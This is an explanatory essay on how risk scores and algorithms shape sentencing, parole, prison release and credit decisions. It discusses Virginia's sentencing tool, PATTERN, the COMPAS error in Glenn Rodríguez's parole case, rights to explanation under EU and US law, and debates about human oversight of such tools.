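After conviction, a probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet that gave points for factors such as age, gender, employment and earlier convictions. If the total was below the cut-off, they ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. For someone facing a prison sentence, the alternative was probation or a shorter stay in jail. The judge could find the score itself in the pages behind the cover sheet.

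Virginia's judges have to justify a sentence in writing if it falls outside the guidelines. The tick for a low-risk offender only widened the range of sentences that counted as within the guidelines, so a judge could still impose the usual prison term without explaining why.

Stevenson and Doleac found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion, but the recommendation did change some decisions. People just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. This means that roughly six of every 100 people just above the cut-off were behind bars because of a point or two, and an appeal court could not tell from the files which six they were.

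Among non-violent offenders overall, neither the share sent to jail or prison nor the average sentence changed. Sentences got shorter for people with low scores and longer for those with high scores. This was supposed to cut crime, because the state was now locking up riskier people in the same number of beds. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the published version (2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

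### Leniency towards the young

Age explains much of this result. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same theft.

The table shows how the tool changed the treatment of defendants under 23 relative to older defendants, and Stevenson and Doleac's estimate of what would have happened if judges had always followed it.

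| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

Judges prevented most of the additional harshness, but they also gave up much of what the tool could have achieved. It could do little to direct prison beds to the riskiest people when judges wouldn't send many of those people to prison.

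The judges may have known that young defendants were riskier and still thought prison was wrong for them. Their overrides look like mistakes if the only aim is to prevent crime. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research, including some of the research on bail, may therefore have overestimated how badly judges predict risk.

According to Stevenson and Doleac, if judges had strictly followed the tool, there would have been less incarceration overall, but young people would have received longer sentences. A legislature that wanted less incarceration without longer sentences for the young could remove age from the score. The score would then be less accurate, because age is one of the best predictors available.

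Harm done by prison doesn't explain why reoffending didn't fall. Stevenson and Doleac tested whether prison makes people more likely to commit crimes later, which would cancel out the crimes it prevents, and found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Another possible reason is that the tool gave judges little new information. Even a better score that the researchers built explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Judges also seem to have used the tool less as time went on.

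The gap between sentences for Black and white defendants did not detectably widen across the state, although the estimates can't rule out a moderate increase. In the courts that responded most to the tool, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score.

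An experiment with more than 300 judges found a similar problem with poverty. The judges read about defendants who differed only in how well off they were. The Appeal reports that adding risk information made judges 15 percentage points less likely to lock up an affluent defendant and 15 points more likely to lock up a poor one. The cases were hypothetical, but the result suggests that judges may interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant.

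Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, by raising the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%. But average sentences fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame if they were lenient, much as the recommendation to release seems to have done in Kentucky.

The state later removed employment and other socioeconomic factors from the tool for non-violent offenders, but this made no measurable difference. By 2016, 46% of the people eligible for that tool scored as low risk, according to *Judging Risk*.

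### PATTERN and early release

A federal prisoner's risk score can matter more after sentencing than before it. The First Step Act of 2018 required a new risk tool for federal prisons, and the Justice Department released one, called PATTERN, in 2019. It classifies prisoners as minimum, low, medium or high risk, using factors such as age, criminal history, behaviour in prison and completed programmes.

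Prisoners can earn time credits by taking part in approved programmes and work, unless their offence excludes them. They can use the credits to move earlier to a halfway house or home confinement, or to start supervised release up to a year early. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of participation, or 15 days if they stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments.

| After 360 days of participation | Low risk | Medium risk |
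|---|---|---|
| Credits earned | Up to 180 days | 120 days |
| Can normally use them | Yes | No |

The second row matters more than the first because a medium-risk prisoner can earn credits and still stay in prison until the end of his term. He can ask the warden for an exception, which the warden can grant if the prisoner isn't a danger to society, has made a real effort to change and is unlikely to reoffend. Without an exception, his score prevents him from using the credits. PATTERN is therefore determinative for the use of credits in a way that COMPAS, at least officially, was not for Loomis's sentence.

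Mistakes in the score therefore have serious consequences. The Justice Department's own review in 2021 found errors in how the tool calculated scores. In January 2022 the US broadcaster NPR reported that about 14,000 people had ended up in the wrong risk category. Someone wrongly rated medium instead of low would have been unable to use any of his credits until the prison system corrected the rating, and the notice of his risk level would not have shown him that the software had miscalculated it.

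In 2022 the department replaced the tool with version 1.3, which corrected the arithmetic. But the review had also found that PATTERN predicted differently for different racial groups. For example, it overestimated the risk of general reoffending for Black women compared with white women.

PATTERN gives prisoners an incentive to complete programmes and stay out of trouble, because doing so can lower their score. But a prisoner with a long record can't change his convictions, and if they keep him in the medium group whatever he does, his incentive to take part is much weaker than that of a prisoner who needs it less.

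### Language models in the courtroom

A language model could help a judge write a decision, advise her on it, or make it. Courts have mostly got into trouble by using AI for writing. In October 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the Senate that staff had used AI tools to prepare orders that went out with serious errors. Neither order was a sentence, and nobody suggested that the AI had chosen the outcome. But a sentencing judge has to explain her reasons, and an appeal court relies on that explanation. If a model drafts it, the written reasons may be sound but have played no part in the decision, which would make a breach of the Loomis limit even harder to detect.

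An early example of advice involved the same guideline as the bank robbery above. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a federal appeal court had to decide whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier has "physically restrained" him, which adds two levels. Judge Kevin Newsom asked several language models what the phrase ordinarily means and described their answers in a separate opinion. The court relied on its own precedents, so the models' answers did not affect the defendant's sentence. But for someone at level 20 with no record, a finding of physical restraint adds at least eight months to the guideline sentence. A judge who gave weight to a model's answer about the phrase would therefore let it influence the sentence, even without asking the model to recommend one.

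In the *Judge AI* experiment, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported him. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges had mostly been swayed by sympathy rather than precedent.

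The model's approach may well be better for an appeal about the law, but it could be a serious fault at sentencing, where a defendant's youth, illness or remorse can be a proper reason for a shorter sentence. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might respond to such facts if the prompt asked it to. The court would then have to state in the prompt how much those facts should count, which judges in Virginia never had to do when they were lenient with young defendants.

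## What the affected person can learn, correct and appeal

Eric Loomis could read 21 of the answers behind his COMPAS score, but he couldn't find out how much any of them affected it. Other people don't know there was a score. Someone who wants to challenge a decision has to learn that an algorithm was involved, get the reasons for the decision, check the data, add any missing facts and persuade someone to review it, and failing at one step makes the later ones much harder.

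### Learning that an algorithm was used

People can often recognise a fully automated refusal because it can arrive seconds after they apply. It is harder for them to notice that an algorithm has advised a human. The Kentucky defendant wasn't on the call when the judge heard that he was a moderate risk, and a borrower whose refusal letter has a loan officer's name on it has little reason to ask about software.

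EU law has the same gap. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about solely automated decisions without being asked, but this duty doesn't clearly extend to software that only advises. The EU AI Act requires notice even when a high-risk system only assists a decision, but that duty doesn't start until December 2027.

Colorado's new law requires a company to send a notice within 30 days if a covered system materially influenced an adverse decision, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The notice must describe the decision and the system's role, and tell the person how to ask for more information. PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* adds that an adverse outcome can include materially worse prices or terms than similar consumers get. Notice may matter most in those cases, since a borrower who got a loan at a high rate usually doesn't know what others paid. But the law doesn't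 cover decisions made before it takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), so it doesn't help someone refused in December 2026.

### Getting reasons

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the same rules apply whether software or a person refuses a credit application. The lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either give specific reasons or tell her how to request them. "You didn't reach our minimum score" isn't specific enough, and the reasons must be the ones that actually counted. If a model's output led to the refusal mainly because of her card balances, the lender can't cite a different reason that sounds better. The July 2026 rule changes concerned discrimination and did not change these requirements.

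The notice can still be thin. A lender may write "length of employment" without saying how long would have been enough.

The EU's main ruling on reasons for automated decisions began when a phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. She asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was good.

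An Austrian court held in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the company had done enough. The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) as case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex its system, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't a good enough explanation, because most people couldn't follow either.

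CK won on the principle more than five years after the first court had ruled for her, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

The AI Act's Article 86 could help more people because it also covers advisory systems. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, a person can ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role and the main elements of the decision if a decision based on the system's output significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, notes that AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. A points table that an officer adds up by hand probably isn't an AI system, so Article 86 wouldn't cover it.

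It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendments kept the Act's general start date and postponed only some duties and types of system. But DLA Piper gives 2 December 2027 as the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in justice and for access to essential services. A lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk before then, so Article 86 would not apply to any of them. A refused borrower can still ask for an explanation, but she may not get one before December 2027.

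### The smallest change that would have brought approval

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for the result to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) argue that companies could give such explanations without revealing how their models work. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) also suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

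Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 600 on this formula:

score = 690 − 4*D* + 5*Y*

*D* is monthly debt payments as a percentage of income, and *Y* is the number of full years in the current job. An applicant earns €3,000 a month, pays €900 of it towards debts and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 690 − (4 × 30) + (5 × 2) = 580, so the lender refuses her.

She needs 20 more points. Each percentage point of debt lowers her score by 4, so *D* has to fall by 20 / 4 = 5 percentage points, to 25%. On her income, that means paying €750 a month instead of €900. The lender could correctly tell her that it would have approved her if her debt payments had been €150 lower, but it could also give her other explanations that are just as true.

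| What would have to change | From | To | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly debt payments | €900 | €750 | 600 |
| Monthly income | €3,000 | €3,600 | 600 |
| Full years in the job | 2 | 6 | 600 |

Calling one of these the smallest change requires comparing €150 of debt payments with four years in a job. The formula doesn't specify how to make that comparison, so the lender can choose which explanation the applicant gets.

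Each row also assumes that everything else stays the same. Suppose she reads the second row and finds a new job that pays €3,600. Her debt payments fall to 25% of her income, but her years in the job drop to zero. Her score is now 690 − 100 + 0 = 590, and the lender refuses her again.

She might instead spend eight months paying off a loan that costs her €150 a month, then find that the lender has raised its cut-off to 620 and that she has to cut her payments by another €150. The lender could prevent this by promising to apply the old cut-off for a year to anyone who makes the change it named, as long as nothing else in the application gets worse. Without such a promise, the explanation describes a past decision, and relying on it as a plan is risky.

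Many people can't act on a counterfactual explanation, which tells them what would have changed the decision. A loan applicant may not have the few thousand euros she would need to pay off an existing loan, and a defendant can't do anything about "you would have been low risk without your 2009 conviction". That explanation could still help him challenge the decision if the conviction belongs to someone else. Counterfactuals are often more useful for finding grounds for a challenge than as advice.

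In an advisory system, a counterfactual based on the score explains only the recommendation. The borrower could change what the software recommends by cutting her debts, but if the employee who refused her was also worried about the value of the house, the employee might still refuse her, so she needs the employee's reasons as well.

### Checking the data and adding missing facts

Suppose the lender's records include a €150 monthly payment on a loan that the borrower paid off last year. The counterfactual she receives would then involve paying off a debt she no longer has. She can discover the error only by seeing the data. The CJEU treated access to the data as a separate right from the explanation of the logic, and the right of access applies whether software or a person made the decision.

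In the US, someone refused a loan because of a credit report can get a free copy of the report if she asks within 60 days. She can dispute mistakes with the credit bureau, which normally has to investigate within 30 days. But correcting the report doesn't reopen the loan application, so she generally has to apply again. If the loan was to buy a house, the house may have been sold to someone else by then.

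Colorado will let people correct factually wrong or materially inaccurate personal data, but companies won't have to correct opinions, predictions or scores, according to Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026). This is partly sensible, since a borrower shouldn't be able to replace an estimated 30% risk with a number she prefers. But she also needs the company to recalculate the score with the corrected data, and she may have to request a review to get that.

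Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) notes that the state privacy law's exception for data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, doesn't block this right to correction. California's privacy law largely exempts the same data, so a refused mortgage applicant will probably get much less from California's new rules than a refused tenant will.

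Correcting the data doesn't help when they are accurate but incomplete. If a determinative system has no place to record that a defendant's sister will drive him to court, her offer can't affect the result unless someone overrides the software. In an advisory system, his lawyer can tell the judge about it, as long as the lawyer is there before the judge decides. A lender could get some of the same benefit by adding a box to its form for anything the other questions missed and showing the answer to whoever reviews the application.

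### How a nominal reviewer can reduce a person's rights

Suppose two EU lenders each use their own model and refuse similar applicants. The first lender's software sends refusals automatically. At the second, an employee looks at each refusal for 40 seconds and clicks "confirm".

If the first lender relies on the GDPR's exceptions for contracts or consent, its applicant can demand an explanation of the algorithm's logic, human involvement and a chance to contest the refusal. The second applicant may have none of these rights, because her lender will argue that a human made the decision. She can reply that the human review was token, but the evidence is in the lender's time stamps and override logs, which she can't see.

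The SCHUFA ruling helps a loan applicant when the lender draws strongly on another company's score, but it helps less when the lender built the model itself. Her best option is probably to complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the logs.

| Right | If software decides alone | If software advises a person | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the logic (GDPR) | Yes | Only if the review is a token one or the SCHUFA ruling applies | In force |
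| Access to personal data and correction (GDPR) | Yes | Yes | In force |
| Explanation of the AI's role (AI Act, Article 86) | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Start date unclear |
| Specific reasons for a credit refusal (US) | Yes | Yes | In force |
| Notice, correction and human review (Colorado) | Yes | Yes, if the software materially influenced the decision | From 1 January 2027 |
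| Explanation of the logic and the outcome (California) | Yes | Only if the person's involvement falls short | From 1 January 2027 |

US credit law avoids this problem when it comes to giving reasons, but it doesn't give anyone a right to human review. A lender can send the couple a notice that meets every legal requirement and never look at their application again.

Colorado requires that the reviewer be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant evidence and not simply default to the software's output. But a company has to provide this review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable". Venable notes that the law doesn't define the phrase, though the state's attorney general has to adopt rules on the law by 1 January 2027. An hour of an underwriter's time costs much more relative to a $500 loan than to a $300,000 mortgage, so people who borrow small amounts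 may get less review.

A person whose request the company ignores may also have trouble enforcing it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), which summarises the bill as it stood before the House amended it, the bill creates no new right for individuals to sue. It leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

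Under California's rules, a company that offers a human appeal instead of an opt-out must let the person submit information for the reviewer to consider, so she can add facts the software missed. But people often don't use rights that depend on a request. Few patients appeal in Medicare Advantage, even though most appeals there succeed.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when police in New York arrested him over an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. A court convicted him of second-degree murder. By 2016 he had spent 26 years in prison, the last ten or so without a disciplinary infraction. He had taken college classes and trained service dogs for wounded veterans. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler tells his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

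In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct" as one of its main concerns. The board made the decision and COMPAS only advised it, so he got a specific reason.

Rodríguez also found the mistake. Question 19 asked the prison employee who filled in the form whether Rodríguez appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues", and the employee had ticked "yes". But Northpointe kept the weights of the questions secret, so Rodríguez couldn't tell from his own form whether that answer had affected his score.

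Other prisoners showed Rodríguez their results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man was reassessed with only that answer changed, from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This was good evidence that one answer had made Rodríguez high-risk, but he had it only because he had been in prison long enough to know men with similar records who trusted him.

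Rodríguez complained to a supervisor. In September the prison's rehabilitation coordinator wrote back that the answer should be changed and that they needed to make sure the board didn't use the original assessment, but nobody changed the answer. He filed a formal grievance, and in January 2017 he went before the board again with the same score. This time the board granted him parole. According to Rodríguez, one commissioner told him he was still young enough to rebuild his life.

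Secrecy made it hard for Rodríguez to prove that the error mattered, but it doesn't explain why the prison failed to fix an answer it had agreed was wrong. That looks like an ordinary administrative failure. Publishing the formula wouldn't have forced anyone to fill in the form again, but a deadline for corrections or a rule against using a disputed score might have.

The case also shows an advantage of advisory systems. If COMPAS had determined parole, the uncorrected answer would have kept him in prison in January. The board could disregard it, although nobody knows whether he would have gone home six months earlier with the right score.

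A high score can also make a refusal easier to justify. Under the New York rules that applied in 2021, if the board departed from the COMPAS scores when it refused parole, it had to identify the score and give an individual reason. The board therefore had to explain more when it refused parole to a prisoner with a low score than when it refused a prisoner whose score was wrongly high.

### The developer's case for secrecy

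Northpointe, now called Equivant, defended its position in *Matter of Rayner v New York State Dept. of Corr* (2023), a case in New York Supreme Court, Albany County. Martha Rayner, a law professor, had used the state's freedom of information law to request the formulas for New York's version of COMPAS, the score ranges that count as low, medium and high, the comparison data and any studies of the tool's accuracy.

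Equivant argued that it had put a great deal of money and work into developing COMPAS and adapting it for New York, and that it recovers this investment by licensing the software. If the state published the formulas and cut-offs, the company said, a competitor could copy them without doing the research and offer New York the same tool for much less. Companies might then stop investing in better tools. Rayner replied that Equivant had faced no competing bid in New York since the 1990s and had already published similar information about other versions. The judge sided with the company and concluded that only the state legislature could make an exception for parole.

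The company's argument is a reasonable case against publishing the formula, but a much weaker one against showing it in confidence to someone who is challenging a score. Two years earlier, in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York had ordered Northpointe to give two of its models and its comparison data to the lawyers for a group of prisoners. The prisoners, who had received life sentences for crimes they committed when young, claimed that COMPAS sometimes counted their youth against them.

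Northpointe objected to their expert, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and prominent critic of COMPAS. The company claimed that giving her access would threaten its existence. The court let her see the material under a strict confidentiality order. She had never worked for a competitor, and the court noted that any harm to Northpointe would be financial and could usually be compensated.

This approach protects the company and still lets someone test the score, but it is expensive. The prisoners in *Flores* needed a federal lawsuit, a team of lawyers and a professor, and they weren't allowed to see the material themselves. The EU has a similar approach. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. Having the authority review the information is probably cheaper for the person.

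Rodríguez only needed to know what his score would have been if the answer to question 19 had been "no". Northpointe or the prison could have told him by running the software again, without revealing the formula. A competitor might be able to reconstruct the formula from thousands of such requests, but the prison could limit requests to answers that a prisoner disputes.

### Whether people think the decision was fair

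People who win usually think a procedure was fairer than people who lose do. An experiment therefore has to vary the outcome and the procedure separately. Suppose applicants rate fairness from 1 to 7, with these invented averages.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Employee with software's advice | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Being approved raises an applicant's fairness rating by 2 points, and having an employee decide instead of software raises it by half a point. Suppose the software approves 80% of its applicants and the employee only 50%. The software's average rating is then 5.1 and the employee's is 5.0, so a simple customer survey would make the software look slightly fairer, even though people rate the employee as fairer when the outcome is the same.

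Experiments suggest that people's judgments of an algorithm's fairness depend heavily on whether it decides in their favour. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, varied both the decision participants received and what they were told about how the algorithm worked. Describing the algorithm as very biased against certain groups lowered participants' fairness ratings, but a favourable result raised them by more. High fairness ratings from successful borrowers are therefore weak evidence that a lender treats people fairly.

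In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found that people asked about hypothetical legal cases considered a human judge fairer than an AI one. Giving the person a hearing and making the AI's decision easier to interpret narrowed the gap. A court that automates a decision can still offer a hearing, but a hearing that can't change the result would only make people feel better about it.

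*Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022), a large survey experiment, found that people rated a human's final decision based on an algorithm's recommendation as about as fair as a mainly human decision, and fairer than a decision by an algorithm alone. But the participants read only short descriptions, so, like real borrowers, they couldn't see whether the human had read the file or just confirmed the recommendation. A lender that adds a nominal reviewer may therefore seem fairer to the people it refuses while giving them fewer rights to challenge the refusal.

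## Choosing how much the algorithm should decide

Adding a human reviewer can make a refusal seem fairer without making it more accurate. An institution therefore needs a better reason to involve a person than seeming fairer. Scholars disagree about what that reason is, and some doubt that there is a general one.

### The case for rules

Two people with the same facts should get the same decision, and a fixed algorithm can guarantee that. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls unwanted variability in judgments "noise". Noise was common among New York's bail judges and among the radiologists who checked blood-clot detection software.

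An algorithm can also be easier to audit. A court can rerun software on 10,000 old cases with one fact changed, but it can't ask a judge to decide them all again. Software can be opaque, but so can judges, who often don't know what swayed them.

Solove and Matsumi reply that consistency can make bias worse. Suppose five lenders each have a different prejudice, and only one is harsh on freelancers. A freelancer refused by that lender can go to the other four. If all five use one algorithm that is harsh on freelancers, she has nowhere else to go. US mortgage applicants are close to that position because three systems assess nearly all ordinary applications.

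This reply is weaker for bail, because a defendant can't choose another judge. A consistent error can also be easier to fix. For example, changing what the care-programme score predicted removed most of its bias against Black patients. But someone had to find the error first, so the case for rules is much weaker when a company won't let outsiders test its software.

### Being owed a judgment

Solove and Matsumi mainly object that algorithms shift decisions towards things that are easy to count. There is a correct answer to whether a man committed a robbery, but not to whether he deserves three years or four. They also argue that emotions such as compassion can help people see what matters.

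*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that people have a right to be treated as exceptions when a rule doesn't fit them. It proposes judging a rule by three factors, individualization, uncertainty and harm. A phone company could probably meet this standard with a fairly crude rule, but a court that sends people to prison would need to do much more.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision by the government:

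1. People might make fewer mistakes overall.
2. The affected person may want to take part and give reasons.
3. A machine may not give individual consideration or reach a reasoned judgment.
4. Machine decisions may have wider effects on society, such as shifting power.

Huq concludes that none of the arguments he considers justifies a general right to a human decision. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also protect due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his aim as improving the machines rather than replacing them with humans. Huq would still keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgments or offer nothing measurable to predict.

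Calibration isn't enough, because a tool can be well calibrated across thousands of applicants and still be wrong about one of them. In one of Huq's own examples, an automated background check mistakenly flagged Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, and she was denied federal housing assistance because of it. Nobody found the error until one person took the trouble to look into the result.

Taylor needed someone who could check her file and correct it. For lending and housing, the argument supports giving applicants access to a competent reviewer more than it supports having a reviewer in every case. Sentencing is different because the decision is itself a moral judgment, so a person should make it.

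### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. He argues there is little evidence that any of these approaches protects people.

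Agencies often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one. Warnings may not help. Solove and Matsumi cite an experiment in which the warnings about COMPAS that Wisconsin requires had no significant effect on participants' decisions.

Green's second criticism is that oversight makes bad tools look acceptable. An agency that couldn't defend letting a tool decide can adopt it anyway by adding a human reviewer. He argues that an agency should improve or stop using a tool that needs frequent overrides.

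The evidence on overrides mostly supports Green, with some exceptions. A few of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the algorithm, and Green himself cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. An agency can add a common missing fact to its software, but it can't anticipate every unusual one.

Green wants agencies to justify a tool in writing before they use it, with evidence that people can oversee it. Agencies would test that oversight in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

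He also suggests how much an algorithm should do.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm helping if rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm helping if rigorous research shows a benefit |

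This is a useful starting point, but it leaves out how well people would do without the algorithm. A clinic might reasonably use mediocre screening software if most of its patients would otherwise get no exam.

### Gatekeeping

Gatekeeping means deciding whether a tool is fit for use before anyone relies on it. Its supporters argue that having people review a bad tool's predictions can't make up for its flaws. They say nobody should use a tool that predicts worse than people do, and reviewers shouldn't second-guess the predictions of one that does better. People would still decide what to do about a prediction.

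This argument leaves out the possibility that people and software make different mistakes. In the bird experiment, the software was less accurate than people but still helped them, so anyone who compared the two only separately would have rejected it. A hospital should therefore also test people and software together.

Gatekeeping works best against errors that no reviewer could notice from a single case. For example, the doctors couldn't see that the care-programme score was too low for thousands of patients.

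### The case against predicting individuals

Some critics object to basing these decisions on predictions about individuals at all, however accurate the tool is on average. Solove and Matsumi point out that nobody can verify a prediction about reoffending when a judge uses it, and that acting on it changes the future. If a judge jails a man as high-risk, he loses his job as a result, and police arrest him again a year later, the detention may have helped make the prediction come true.

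Another objection is that people should be able to avoid a burden by behaving differently. A defendant can't choose to be older, yet the Public Safety Assessment counts his age.

The first objection is only partly right. Although a court can't verify a single prediction, it can check hundreds of them, and a randomised trial can measure how the court's decisions affect what people do.

A more basic reply to both objections is that judges make predictions anyway. If a court gives up its risk score but the law still lets judges jail people they consider dangerous, they will make their own predictions, which are harder to check. To avoid this, critics would have to oppose all detention based on predicted risk. That position is coherent, but it requires changing bail law, including in courts that have never used an algorithm.

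How much an algorithm should decide depends largely on how its prediction is used. A court could use the same score that informs jail decisions to choose which defendants to phone before a hearing or offer a lift. Someone wrongly flagged would then get an unnecessary phone call instead of a week in jail. Predicting a disease also raises fewer objections, because the prediction usually benefits the patient.

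### Who gets blamed

When a reviewer approves a bad output, the institution can blame her for not catching it, even if it gave her 40 seconds and half the file. Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline.

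The investigation was poor, but the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose it produces 100 matches, of which 96 are wrong. A fairly good investigator might accept all four correct matches and reject 90% of the wrong ones. She would still accept about ten wrong matches, so more than two-thirds of the matches she approved would be wrong.

The people who bought the system and decided how officers should use it therefore bear more of the responsibility. A reviewer who ignores plain evidence deserves some blame, but the institution should answer to the affected person either way. English administrative law seems to support this view. Oswald (2018) argues in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* that using an algorithm is unlikely to excuse a public body for giving worse reasons.

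### What Article 14 asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) and the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system should be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do,
- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
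- disregard, override or reverse the output, and
- stop the system.

Companies that supply a system must make this oversight possible, and those that use one must provide competent overseers, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. These duties are stricter than requiring a person to click "confirm". But a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still be subject to it, and nothing in the list requires a lender to show that its staff catch errors.

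Article 14 has a tougher rule for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that EU or national law can exempt some police, migration, border and asylum uses where the rule would be disproportionate. A case like the one in Detroit could therefore be exempt.

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement, until 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into products, which can include medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight bodies.

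### Two cut-offs for 10,000 applications

A lender can let software decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to staff.

Suppose the hypothetical lender with 10,000 applications a month knows how many people in each score range would default. (A real lender could only estimate this.)

| Score | Applications | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660 or more | 6,000 | 240 | 5,760 |
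| 600 to 659 | 1,500 | 210 | 1,290 |
| 560 to 599 | 1,000 | 290 | 710 |
| Under 560 | 1,500 | 750 | 750 |

With two cut-offs, the software approves everyone who scores 660 or above and refuses everyone who scores under 560. Staff spend 20 minutes on each of the 2,500 applications in between. We assume staff refuse 300 of the 500 people who would default and approve 1,500 of the 2,000 who would repay.

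The lender could also automate only approvals and have staff review everyone who scores under 660. Among people who score under 560, staff might, for example, refuse 650 of the 750 who would default and approve 200 of the 750 who would repay.

| | Software alone, cut-off at 600 | Two cut-offs | Only approvals automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approvals | 7,500 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Automatic refusals | 2,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
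| Reviews | 0 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Approved, default | 450 | 440 | 540 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 1,460 | 1,250 | 1,050 |
| Total errors | 1,910 | 1,690 | 1,590 |
| Staff hours | 0 | 833 | 1,333 |

Compared with software alone, two cut-offs prevent 10 defaults and let 210 more people who would repay get a loan. If a default costs five times what the lender earns on a repaid loan, the lender gains as much as it would from (10 × 5) + 210 = 260 more repaid loans. The review is then worthwhile for the lender if the profit on one repaid loan exceeds the cost of about 3.2 hours of staff time (833 hours / 260), which is plausible for a mortgage but not for a $500 loan.

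These gains depend on the staff being better than the software at judging the middle group. If they just confirm its recommendations, the lender pays for 833 hours and gets the same 1,910 errors. The gains also depend on staff concentrating on a quarter of the files, because the same 833 hours spread over all 10,000 would allow only five minutes for each.

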